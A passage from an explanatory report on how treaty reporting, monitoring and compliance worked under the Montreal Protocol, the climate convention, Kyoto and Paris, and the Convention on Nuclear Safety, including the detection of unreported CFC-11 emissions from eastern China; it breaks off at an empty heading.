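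If a party appears to have missed a limit, the case goes to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties from different regions. The secretariat, another party, or the party itself can raise the case. The committee looks for a settlement and makes recommendations to the annual meeting of the parties, which can offer help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the party's rights under the protocol, such as those on trade or funding.

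In May 1995 Russia, together with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, told the other parties that it would have difficulty meeting the 1996 deadline for ending CFCs. Its economy had shrunk after the Soviet collapse, and its factories still supplied CFCs to much of the region. Because it was classed as a developed country, it had no access to the Multilateral Fund.

In December 1995 the parties supported international help for Russia but asked for more data and a detailed plan. They also restricted its exports, mainly to other former Soviet states. Russia objected to the restrictions, but the other parties adopted the decision anyway. The Global Environment Facility, a separate fund run with the World Bank and United Nations agencies, paid for much of the conversion on the condition that Russia cooperate with the Implementation Committee. In 1998 donor governments agreed to pay for closing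 the remaining factories, and Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

This arrangement suited a government that admitted it had a problem and needed money to fix it. It was much less useful when a government reported no production because illegal factories had hidden their output or officials had concealed it.

### A slower decline in CFC-11

The protocol required all countries to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, by 2010. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but the leaks should shrink as the gas left in the foam runs out, so the amount in the air should fall faster each year.

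Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that emissions had risen. In air samples from 12 remote sites run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and its partners, the concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 ± 0.3 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 ± 0.2 between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

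Two other changes pointed to new emissions in the Northern Hemisphere. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres grew by 50 per cent. After 2012, CFC-11 measured at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii also began to rise and fall in autumn with industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. Those other gases had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009.

### How to estimate emissions from the air

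Nobody can measure the world's emissions of CFC-11 directly, but scientists can work them out from how much the air holds and how fast the gas breaks down. If B is the amount in the air, τ the average lifetime of the gas and ΔB the change in that amount over a year, then yearly emissions are

E = B/τ + ΔB.

In rounded figures, the air holds 5,400 thousand tonnes of CFC-11, and the gas lasts 52 years on average. About 5,400 ÷ 52 = 104 thousand tonnes therefore break down each year, or roughly 2 per cent, the same share that the Associated Press (2018) gives. The earlier decline of 2.1 parts per trillion a year equals about 50 thousand tonnes, and the later decline of 1.0 equals about 24 thousand. So

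earlier emissions = 104 − 50 = 54 thousand tonnes a year

later emissions = 104 − 24 = 80 thousand tonnes a year.

This suggests a rise of 26 thousand tonnes a year, twice the 13 ± 5 thousand published by Montzka and colleagues. They put average emissions at 54 ± 3 thousand tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67 ± 3 thousand in 2014–2016.

Most of the difference comes from two shortcuts in the simple calculation. It uses the same amount of gas for both periods, but the air held roughly 5,800 thousand tonnes midway through the earlier one. About 112 thousand tonnes a year were breaking down at that time, so emissions were closer to 62 thousand tonnes a year and the rise was about 18 thousand. The calculation also uses the period of slowest decline, mid-2015 to mid-2017. The published average starts in 2014, when the decline had probably not yet slowed as much.

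The exact lifetime, estimated at between 43 and 67 years, matters less. In the simple calculation, choosing the shortest lifetime instead of the longest would add about 45 thousand tonnes to both emission figures but leave the difference between them at 26 thousand tonnes. Scientists could therefore be much surer that emissions had risen than of how large they were.

Changes in air circulation could make the true rise smaller still. CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, so if winds carry less of it there, the concentration near the ground falls more slowly even without new emissions. The estimate of 13 thousand tonnes assumes steady circulation. When Montzka and colleagues ran more detailed models with the winds of those years, they found that the estimate might be up to 50 per cent too high. But circulation could not explain everything, because with constant emissions the models showed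 CFC-11 falling faster than observed and no growing difference between the hemispheres.

The researchers also considered leaks from old foam, which held most of the 1.42 million tonnes of CFC-11 still in products and equipment in 2008. To explain the measurements, the share escaping each year would have had to double in about 15 years. Demolishing old buildings might release more, but that increase should have begun in rich countries, and US emissions had fallen. The researchers concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

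### Tracing the source to eastern China

The remote stations could show that emissions had risen but not exactly where, because the gas had mixed with so much other air before it reached them. In 2019 Matt Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two stations much closer to the likely source. Polluted air from the mainland reached these stations in short bursts. The scientists used weather data to model where each burst had come from, as some of them explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

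They estimated that eastern China emitted 7.0 ± 3.0 thousand tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. They found no significant increase in the other regions with suitable stations, but much of the world had no such stations, so nobody could say where the rest came from.

The measurements also could not identify the industry responsible. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes earlier reports by the *New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. Chinese officials told the other parties in 2018 and 2019 that inspectors had found some banned chemicals. According to the science news service idw, the amounts were very small compared with what the air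 measurements implied. The authorities also reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production facilities.

Emissions then fell quickly. NOAA (2021) reports that the world emitted 52 ± 10 thousand tonnes of CFC-11 in 2019, 18 ± 6 thousand fewer than in 2018. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) estimates that the region's emissions were down to 5.0 ± 1.0 thousand tonnes in 2019, compared with about 7.2 thousand before 2013. Some damage is still to come, because some of the illegally produced CFC-11 had not yet escaped. Between 90 and 725 thousand additional tonnes may have remained in foam and other products at the start of 2020.

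Judging by the timing, the measurements probably led to the fall in emissions. Emissions had stayed high for about five years, then dropped within roughly a year of the first paper, while Chinese authorities were closing factories. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* also credits the studies and the investigations on the ground with prompting the crackdown. This is stronger evidence that monitoring changed conduct than anything in the sulphur negotiations. However, the measurements helped to enforce a limit that already existed, and China had already accepted money to stop production.

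### What the reports missed

National reports did not reveal the breach, because a government can report only what it knows and chooses to disclose. The secretariat could check the arithmetic in China's report, but a false or mistaken zero would still have passed. The air samples were verification in the strict sense, because they came from stations China did not control.

That verification was possible because the nearest stations happened to lie downwind of Shandong and Hebei, in countries whose scientists already measured these gases. If the factories had been in a region without nearby stations, the remote sites would probably still have detected the rise, but nobody could have traced it to particular provinces. Even with the stations in place, about five years passed between the rise and the first published warning.

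### The monitoring network in 2026

The parties have spent several years discussing how to fill the gaps. By November 2025, experts were assessing possible sites for new stations and refining cost estimates (Ozone Secretariat, 2025). At the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, delegates discussed stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South. They also discussed who would run and pay for the stations, who could use the data, and who would be liable. The Ozone Secretariat reports that delegates could not agree on matters such as the arrangements for host countries, and took no decision.

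Existing measurements are also at risk. In September 2026, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

The ozone layer is recovering, but unevenly from year to year. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 Antarctic hole was among the smallest in decades, with a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. Weather caused a greater loss in 2026, but NOAA (2026) still considers the long-term recovery on track. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 in the Arctic and 2066 in the Antarctic. The scientific panel has published the executive summary of its next assessment and plans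 to release the full report at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

Some of the remaining emissions do not breach any limit. The protocol exempts chemicals that factories use as feedstock, on the assumption that very little escapes, but the 2022 assessment found larger emissions than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research suggesting that these emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

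Reports and measurements also differ for HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. IISD gives the warming effect of HFC-23 as 14,800 times that of carbon dioxide over a century. The Kigali Amendment requires parties to destroy the gas as far as practicable, but the air contains more of it than their reported emissions can explain. Customs and sales records are little help in checking these reports, because factories vent the gas instead of selling it. In November 2026 the parties asked the scientific panel for more analysis and encouraged governments to voluntarily share emission estimates based on air measurements.

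## Climate: from national inventories to the Kyoto limits and back to reporting in Paris

When governments negotiated the climate convention in 1991 and 1992, they followed the recent and apparently successful model of the ozone treaties. They agreed on a framework treaty first and added numerical limits five years later, in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. But the limits never covered most of the world's emissions, because developing countries had none, the United States did not ratify the protocol, and Canada withdrew. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments returned to something closer to the original convention. Each country now chooses its own target, and the binding duties are mainly to submit it, report on progress and accept review.

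### What the 1992 convention required

Malta brought climate change to the United Nations General Assembly in 1988. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments, published its first report in 1990, and the Assembly launched treaty negotiations that December. Governments adopted the convention on 9 May 1992, after missing their first deadline, and it entered into force on 21 March 1994. Depledge (2019), in *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC*, writes that the drafters knew the convention's commitments would not be enough and expected later agreements to strengthen them.

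The convention's objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but it gives no figure for that level. Scientists could not yet link particular concentrations to particular kinds of damage, and how much damage counts as dangerous is partly a political question.

All parties to the climate convention must publish inventories of their emissions, adopt programmes to limit them and report on what they have done. The text, in the United Nations' *Report of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (1992), adds duties for the countries listed in Annex I, which were the OECD members of the time and the more industrialised countries of the former Eastern bloc. These countries had to report on their policies within six months of joining, "with the aim of returning individually or jointly to their 1990 levels"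 of emissions. The date for this, the end of the decade, appears only in a different subparagraph. Depledge finds broad agreement that the wording amounts to a target for 2000, and that the target is not legally binding.

The funding rules also favour reporting. Rich countries must pay the "full costs" of developing countries' reports, but only the "incremental costs" of their measures to cut emissions, and only if the fund's managers approve them.

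The Annex I countries met the aim as a group, with emissions in 2000 more than 6 per cent below the 1990 level. But the collapse of the former Eastern bloc's economies hid increases in many of the other countries.

### How a national inventory works

Nobody measures a country's greenhouse gas emissions directly. Officials estimate them by multiplying the amount of each activity by an emission factor, the amount of gas that one unit of the activity typically releases. For coal burned in power stations, the calculation might be:

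10 million tonnes of coal × 2.4 tonnes of CO₂ per tonne of coal = 24 million tonnes of CO₂.

They repeat this for oil, gas, cement, livestock, landfills and many other sources, then convert the other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a century. Under Kyoto's first accounting rules, a tonne of methane counted as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A million cows that each released 100 kilograms of methane a year would add the equivalent of 2.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the annual total.

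Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Carbon dioxide from burning fuel is relatively easy to estimate because governments tax fuel, companies record its sale, and the carbon content of a given fuel varies little. Methane from cattle is harder to estimate because it depends on breed and feed, as is nitrous oxide from fields, which depends on soil and weather. Forests are harder still because they absorb carbon as they grow and release it when they burn or decay.

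An inventory is therefore a form of reporting, not monitoring. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958 and know well how fast the total is rising. But oceans, soils and plants exchange far more of the gas with the air than people emit, so one country's contribution is difficult to isolate. CFC-11 has no natural sources, which made the illegal Chinese production much easier to find.

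The main check on inventories is expert review. The secretariat picks a team from a list of specialists nominated by governments, and no reviewer examines their own country. The team looks for missing sources, compares the figures with earlier years and similar countries, and checks fuel use against international energy statistics. It sends questions to the government, which can correct its figures. The team then publishes a report with recommendations.

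Reporting and reviewing national inventories is slow. Industrialised countries submit each year's data about 15 months after the year ends, and the review report on Canada's figures for 2011 came out in April 2014. Reviewers are also better at finding bad methods than false inputs. In 2015 China raised its official coal figures for several recent years, by as much as 17 per cent for one of them. The correction came from China's own economic census, not from international reviewers.

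### The first review and the Berlin Mandate

Under the convention, the parties had to review the industrialised countries' commitments at their first conference, held in Berlin from 28 March to 7 April 1995. Small island states had already proposed a protocol that would require those countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20 per cent below the 1990 level by 2005.

Governments were far apart, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on United Nations environmental talks. Oil exporters and China argued that neither the science nor the industrialised countries' first reports gave enough basis for negotiating. The United States spoke of "new aims" and generally avoided the word "protocol". Some rich countries wanted the more industrialised developing countries to take on commitments too, but developing countries consistently rejected this.

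India had opposed a protocol, but in Berlin it wrote the first draft of a decision to negotiate one and gathered 72 developing countries behind a version of it. Angela Merkel, Germany's environment minister and the president of the conference, spent the last night going between delegations to settle the text.

The parties agreed that the existing commitments were inadequate, according to India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* (1996). Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, called for numerical limits on industrialised countries' emissions by dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. It also ruled out new commitments for developing countries. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Venezuela recorded formal reservations.

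National reports seem to have contributed less to this outcome than the review clause did. Opponents even used the reports as a reason to wait. The drafters had expected the 1992 commitments to prove too weak, and they required governments to review them by a fixed date. India's change of position was important, but the limits it asked for would not apply to India.

The clause worked only once. It called for a second review by the end of 1998, but developing countries wanted to examine whether rich countries had carried out their commitments, while rich countries wanted to examine whether the commitments were enough. Depledge reports that the item had stayed unresolved on the provisional agenda of every conference since.

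### The Kyoto limits and how they worked

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997. The industrialised countries agreed to cut their combined emissions of six gases to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average between 2008 and 2012. Each had its own binding target. The European Community accepted an 8 per cent cut, the United States 7 per cent, and Japan and Canada 6 per cent each. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at the 1990 level, and Australia could increase its emissions by 8 per cent.

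These figures came from bargaining. The UNFCCC secretariat had looked for earlier treaties that based national limits directly on population or economic output, and it reported in a note to the negotiators that it had found none. It also found few precedents for market methods, though the Montreal Protocol and the 1994 sulphur protocol had limited versions of them. Kyoto went much further, largely because the United States insisted on emissions trading.

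A country's limit worked as a five-year budget. If it emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and promised an 8 per cent cut, it received

5 × 100 × 0.92 = 460 million units,

each worth one tonne. At the end it had to hold a unit for every tonne it had emitted. If it emitted 95 million tonnes a year, or 475 million in all, it needed another 15 million units. It could buy them from another industrialised country, or earn credits by paying for projects that reduced emissions elsewhere. Projects in developing countries came under the Clean Development Mechanism. Some forestry and land use also counted.

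Suppose a country had to stay at its 1990 level of 100 million tonnes a year, but its industry had since collapsed and it emitted only 65 million. Over five years it received 500 million units, used 325 million and could sell the other 175 million without having done anything about climate change. Critics called this surplus "hot air", and Russia and Ukraine had a great deal of it.

Expert reviewers had more power under Kyoto than under the convention. They could replace a doubtful figure with their own cautious estimate, or refer a problem to a compliance committee. The committee's facilitative branch gave advice, and its enforcement branch could suspend a country from emissions trading. It suspended Greece in 2008 because the country's inventory system did not meet the rules. Governments now had a financial reason to report properly, since they could not use the market otherwise.

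The penalty for missing a target was weaker than it looked. The country had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent, so a shortfall of 15 million units would have become 19.5 million. But the penalty had no effect on a country that refused a target for the next period. The protocol also required an amendment to make any penalty legally binding, and the parties never adopted one.

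### Entry into force without the United States

In July 1997, five months before Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that set limits for industrialised countries but none for developing countries in the same period. The exemption that had won the support of India and other developing countries for the Berlin Mandate therefore made American ratification very unlikely. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in March 2001.

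His decision nearly stopped the protocol from taking effect. It needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1 per cent, Russia for 17.4 per cent and the rest for only 46.5 per cent, so without the United States, the protocol could not take effect unless Russia ratified it.

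Other governments made concessions. Babiker, Jacoby and colleagues write that the rules agreed in Bonn and Marrakesh in 2001 effectively relaxed the targets for Japan, Canada and Russia and allowed unrestricted emissions trading. Russia ratified the protocol in November 2004, and it entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, but its emissions kept growing. It gave notice of withdrawal on 15 December 2011, and under the protocol's rules this took effect one year later, 16 days before the end of the period its target covered. It never had to show whether it had met the target, or to buy emission units to cover the gap.

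Canada nevertheless kept reporting under the convention. *Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (UNFCCC, 2014) records that Canada submitted its next two annual inventories on time but left out the extra information that Kyoto required. It was legally uncertain whether Canada still owed that information for the period before it withdrew, and the secretariat's note gives arguments on both sides.

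### Compliance with Kyoto

In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) examined the final data for the 36 countries that took part in the whole first period. All 36 formally complied, but nine emitted more than their targets allowed and covered the difference with units from elsewhere. According to *Final Kyoto analysis shows 100% compliance* (2016), these were Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland, and their total excess was about 1 per cent of the average annual emissions covered by the limits.

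Together, the 36 countries committed to cut emissions by 4 per cent from 1990 levels and actually cut them by 24 per cent, according to Morel and Shishlov (2014) in *Four key lessons for the 2015 Paris Agreement*. Morel and Shishlov attribute most of the difference to "hot air", the surplus allowances that former Eastern bloc countries held because their emissions had fallen with their economies after 1990.

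According to the 2016 study, the countries beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Hot air accounted for about 2.2 billion tonnes of this. The rules on forestry and land use contributed another 0.4 billion. Shishlov and colleagues stress that the group would still have met its target if only one of these factors had been removed. Together they come to 2.6 billion tonnes, so with both removed the group would have missed its target by about 0.2 billion. If the United States and Canada had taken part, the margin would have been about 1 billion tonnes smaller.

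### Estimates of Kyoto's effect

Because some targets were so easy to meet, economists have tried to estimate what emissions would have been without the limits. Self-selection complicates these estimates, as it does studies of the air pollution protocols. The problem is unusually severe here because nearly all the countries with targets were rich or formerly communist, while nearly all the others were developing.

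Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr addressed this using membership of the International Criminal Court. Countries that joined the court were more likely to accept a Kyoto target, but joining should not by itself affect how much coal a country burns. The part of Kyoto participation that court membership predicts should therefore be less distorted by a country's existing energy plans. They estimated that the targets reduced domestic carbon dioxide emissions by about 7 per cent in a 2012 paper, and by about 10 per cent in a second paper a year later. The method assumes that court membership and emissions are otherwise unrelated, which is open to doubt because enthusiasm for international institutions often goes with support for green policies.

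The 2012 paper also counted the emissions from making each country's imports. On that measure, Kyoto had no effect. Countries with targets emitted less at home, but a larger share of the emissions from what they consumed came from imports. Kyoto had nothing like the Montreal Protocol's consumption limits and trade bans to prevent this.

Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, argue that the earlier estimates of a 7 to 10 per cent cut in domestic emissions are spurious, because emissions in countries without targets were already growing faster before Kyoto. They also suspect that including Eastern Europe exaggerated the effect, because emissions there had collapsed for other reasons.

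They used synthetic control, a method that builds an artificial twin for each country out of places without targets. It chooses weights wⱼ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, so that the weighted average closely follows the real country's emissions before it ratified. The estimated effect in a later year t is

effect = Yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ,

where Yₜ is the real country's emissions and Yⱼₜ is the emissions of place j. A negative result means that the country emitted less than its twin.

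Almer and Winkler studied 15 Western countries with data up to 2010. They built the twins first from other countries and then from American states. To test for chance, they ran the same calculation on places that had no target. They treated an effect as significant only if its size relative to how well the twin had fitted beforehand was larger than for all 19 places in the test.

Almer and Winkler found no significant reduction in emissions when they compared the 15 countries with other countries. When they used American states as the comparison, they found one significant reduction, of 12 per cent in Belgium in 2005, and many significant results showing higher emissions. On average, the 15 countries emitted slightly more than the twins they were compared with. In the 2017 journal version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, they conclude that there is "very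 little evidence" of a reduction.

Some of the twins are odd, however. Portugal's is just Nevada, which also makes up 93 per cent of Spain's and 73 per cent of Canada's. Nevada's largest coal-fired power station closed at the end of 2005, and in the results for 2006 Canada went from 5 per cent below its twin to 11 per cent above it. The results were similar when Almer and Winkler left out Nevada and Delaware, so this closure does not explain the overall finding, but it shows how much one local event can affect a country's estimate.

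A small effect would also have been hard to detect with this method. Before ratification, the twins built from American states typically differed from the real country's emissions by between 2 and 12 per cent, depending on the country, and those built from other countries by 5 to 19 per cent. Errors of that size could easily hide a real cut of 7 per cent. The method does detect large changes: when Almer and Winkler applied it to Poland after 1989, they found that by 2000 its emissions were 42 per cent below those of its American twin.

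*The Kyoto protocol* (Maamoun, 2019) used a more flexible version called generalised synthetic control. This method estimates influences that many countries share, such as recessions and fuel prices, and how strongly each country responded to them before the protocol. It then projects those responses forward, without having to build a twin from a mixture of other places. According to *Yes, it was a success*, Climate Foresight's interview with Nada Maamoun, the countries that ratified emitted about 7 per cent less than they would have without Kyoto.

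Research on the EU's market in emission permits, one of the policies that governments used to meet their targets, supports the same conclusion. The market opened in 2005 for power stations and heavy industry. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that it prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 per cent. That is almost half of the reduction that EU governments had promised under Kyoto. Almer and Winkler could have missed a cut of this size, since it is smaller than most of their margins of error.

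Kyoto probably reduced emissions in the countries that had targets, by several per cent at most, and some of those emissions may have moved abroad. This made little difference to global emissions. The countries with targets produced about a quarter of the world's emissions by 2010, so a 7 per cent cut in theirs would have lowered the total by less than 2 per cent. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry grew by about half between 1990 and 2012.

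### From Kyoto to national pledges

In Doha in 2012, the parties agreed to extend the limits for a second period, from 2013 to 2020, but Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused new targets. The Doha amendment needed so many ratifications that it entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

Negotiations on a broader treaty had already failed in Copenhagen in December 2009. Developing countries wanted new Kyoto targets for rich countries, while rich countries wanted the United States and the large developing countries included. IEEP's *Manual of European Environmental Policy* (2012) describes how 25 to 30 countries wrote a short accord in the last two days. The full conference agreed only to "take note" of it, but invited governments to register pledges by the end of January 2010. Many governments that would not accept limits set by others were willing to set their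 own. According to Depledge, all the industrialised countries and 57 developing countries registered pledges.

The Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, made this a permanent system. Every party must submit a target, called a nationally determined contribution, and replace it every five years with a new one that should go further. As in the 1992 convention, the wording on domestic measures is soft: a party must pursue them "with the aim" of achieving its target, but it has no legal duty to meet it.

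American domestic law was one reason for this design, because President Obama could accept an agreement without a Senate vote if it contained no new binding emission limits. On the final day, American officials noticed that the text said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. They refused to accept the agreement until the word was changed to "should", and the secretariat read out the change as a technical correction.

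| | Convention, 1992 | Kyoto, 1997 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a target | Industrialised countries, collectively or individually | Industrialised countries that ratified | Every party |
| Who sets it | The treaty | The treaty, after bargaining | Each government |
| Must a party achieve it? | No | Yes | No |
| Reporting | All parties, with much stricter rules for industrialised countries | Extra accounts from countries with targets | All parties, under common rules with some flexibility for developing countries |
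| If a party falls short | No penalty | Larger cut next time; loss of trading rights | Questions and advice from a committee that cannot punish |

The Paris Agreement greatly strengthened the duty to report. Under the convention, developing countries had reported irregularly, and experts had reviewed their inventories less closely than those of rich countries. Since the end of 2024, all parties have had to submit a transparency report every two years, with an inventory and an account of progress towards their targets, except that the smallest and poorest countries may choose when to report. Experts review the reports, and other governments can ask questions in a public session.

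Supporters of the Paris design point out that nearly every country joined and set a target, including China and India, which had no limits under Kyoto. They also argue that the five-year cycle makes governments return with stronger pledges. Projections made before Paris commonly put warming by 2100 at 3.5 to 4°C. In November 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme put it at 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments carried out their pledges in full, down from 2.6 to 2.8°C a year earlier. Cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries account for some of this improvement, though, and it is hard to tell how much would have happened without the agreement.

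Critics reply that a target without a duty to achieve it is only a statement of intent. The same assessment estimated that existing policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming, so governments were not doing enough to meet even the goals they had chosen. Governments also treat their procedural duties loosely. Only about a dozen parties submitted new targets by the February 2025 deadline, although most of the others did so later.

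Governments show no sign of returning to limits set by treaty. The Third World Network reports that at the November 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, the negotiators of the main political text worked under agreed "guardrails", one of which was that each country would continue to set its own targets. The next collective review of progress, the second global stocktake, is due in 2028.

### The position in December 2026

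By late 2025, more than 100 of the nearly 200 parties had submitted their first transparency reports, including the European Union, Japan and China. China had never before faced reporting rules this close to those for rich countries. Many of the parties that had not reported were poor countries that are allowed to choose their own timing. The second round is due on 31 December 2026.

The United States is no longer a party to the Paris Agreement. It first left in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021. President Trump's administration gave notice again on 27 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated that the second withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to the warming expected under countries' pledges.

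In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved that year. A withdrawal takes effect no sooner than a year after the United Nations receives written notice, so the United States remains a party until at least January 2027 and still owes an annual inventory. It missed the April 2025 deadline for submitting one, for the first time in almost three decades of reporting, even though it was under no binding limit. Canada kept submitting its data after it left Kyoto to escape such a limit.

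Leaving the convention would also make it harder to rejoin the Paris Agreement, because only parties to the convention can join the agreement. American lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention based on the 1992 vote or would need a new one.

Withdrawing from a climate treaty does not end all of a country's duties, according to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court. In an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025, it found that customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty, requires them to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that breaches this duty may have to stop the conduct and compensate other states that can show it caused them damage.

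The court also read the Paris Agreement more strictly than many governments had. It held that a party's target must reflect its highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing adequately to limiting warming to 1.5°C, and that the party must make serious efforts to achieve it. These are duties of conduct, so a government that tried hard but missed its target would not necessarily be in breach.

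The opinion is not binding, and the court did not calculate a limit for any country. A government can sue another there only if both have accepted the court's jurisdiction. But national courts can use the court's reasoning, and a transparency report that shows a government making little effort could become evidence against that government.

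## Nuclear safety and biodiversity: conventions where reporting led to no numerical limits

The air pollution, ozone and climate conventions all led to numerical limits, so on their own they cannot show that reporting produces limits. Suppose twenty conventions require governments to report, and three of them later gain limits. Anyone who studied only those three would find that reporting came first every time, and would miss the seventeen where governments reported for decades and no limits followed. Villalobos and Maas write that many framework conventions have been ineffective.

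Governments have reported for more than 25 years under both the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. Neither treaty has added a binding numerical limit on the harm it addresses. Two cases cannot show how often reporting fails to lead to limits, but they show that reporting alone does not guarantee them.

### A nuclear treaty without technical standards

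Governments drafted the nuclear convention after the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl. Many Soviet-designed reactors still lacked emergency cooling or a structure to contain a radioactive release. According to *Nuclear Safety* (1993), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), officials from 21 of 24 countries opposed binding technical standards and international enforcement. All but one of the 21 had nuclear plants running or under construction. The three countries in favour had none, but their neighbours did, so they faced a risk that came largely from abroad, as Norway and Sweden did with acid rain.

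Opponents said safety was a national responsibility and reactors differed too much for one set of detailed rules. American officials feared a "lowest common denominator", with international standards weaker than many national ones. Several governments also thought countries with the worst reactors would refuse to sign a strict treaty. Two of the three countries in favour replied that Western plants already exceeded the proposed standards, which were meant to bring the worst reactors up to a minimum.

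The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) commits parties to principles rather than "detailed safety standards", as the majority had wanted. Each party must have a regulator that is separate from any body promoting nuclear power, and must assess its plants throughout their lives. Nobody may receive a radiation dose above the legal limit, but each country sets that limit itself. Older plants need all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If a plant cannot be upgraded, its government should plan to close it, but may consider energy supply and economic effects when deciding how soon.

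The convention entered into force on 24 October 1996. It has no procedure for adding protocols, so parties that want a stricter rule have to amend the treaty or negotiate a new one.

### Peer review behind closed doors

The parties review one another's reports every three years. IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Each government submits a report on how it has carried out the convention, seven and a half months before the meeting.
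2. Other governments read it and send written questions, which it should answer at least a month before the meeting.
3. At the meeting, the parties divide into groups. Each government presents its report to its group and takes further questions.
4. The group agrees on a review of each country, listing good practices and problems to work on before the next meeting.

The debates are confidential so that officials can speak frankly about weaknesses. Since 2017 the secretariat has published each national report after the meeting unless the government objects. The parties must also adopt a public summary by consensus, which makes it hard to include anything one of them disputes. After the 2023 meeting, a group of governments complained that the summary did not accurately reflect important discussions (European External Action Service, *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth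 Review Meeting*, 2023).

Governments submit reports and take questions about them, but little of what they report is verified. The agency sends experts to examine regulators and power plants only when a government invites them.

The latest meeting took place in April 2026. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026), the convention had 98 parties, 37 of which had nuclear plants in operation, under construction or permanently shut down. Governments asked 5,481 written questions and left only 79 unanswered. But 33 parties asked no questions. Thirteen parties, none of which has a nuclear power plant, submitted no report, and 11 others, including China, submitted theirs late. Iran has a nuclear power plant but has never joined the convention.

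### Fukushima and the Swiss amendment

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and more than 160,000 people fled. Japan had told the other parties a year earlier that it "has ensured implementation" of the convention. But Mark Hibbs, a nuclear policy specialist, writes in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (2015) that Japan appears to have fallen short on the independence of its regulator and the siting of its plants.

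Better information might not have prevented the accident. European countries had strengthened their plants after a flood at Blayais in France in 1999, and Japanese operators knew about it, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012). In 2008, preliminary simulations also suggested that the plant's owner was seriously underestimating the tsunami risk. The regulator received them on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

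Russia and Switzerland soon proposed making the agency's safety standards and peer reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland made a narrower proposal to amend the article on plant design. IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) contains the wording of the amendment and of the declaration that replaced it.

| | Convention, 1994 | Swiss amendment, 2013 | Vienna Declaration, 2015 |
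|---|---|---|---|
| New plants | Several layers of protection against radioactive releases | Design must aim to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination off site | Similar aim, with more detail on early and large releases |
| Existing plants | Reasonably practicable improvements | The same aims as for new plants, to identify and make "appropriate" improvements | Regular assessments and reasonably practicable improvements |
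| Legal force | Binding | Binding on parties that ratify | Not binding |

Even the Swiss amendment set no numerical limit, so governments would still have had to decide how much contamination counted as long-term and which improvements were appropriate. For existing plants, the declaration added little to what the convention already required.

### The objections

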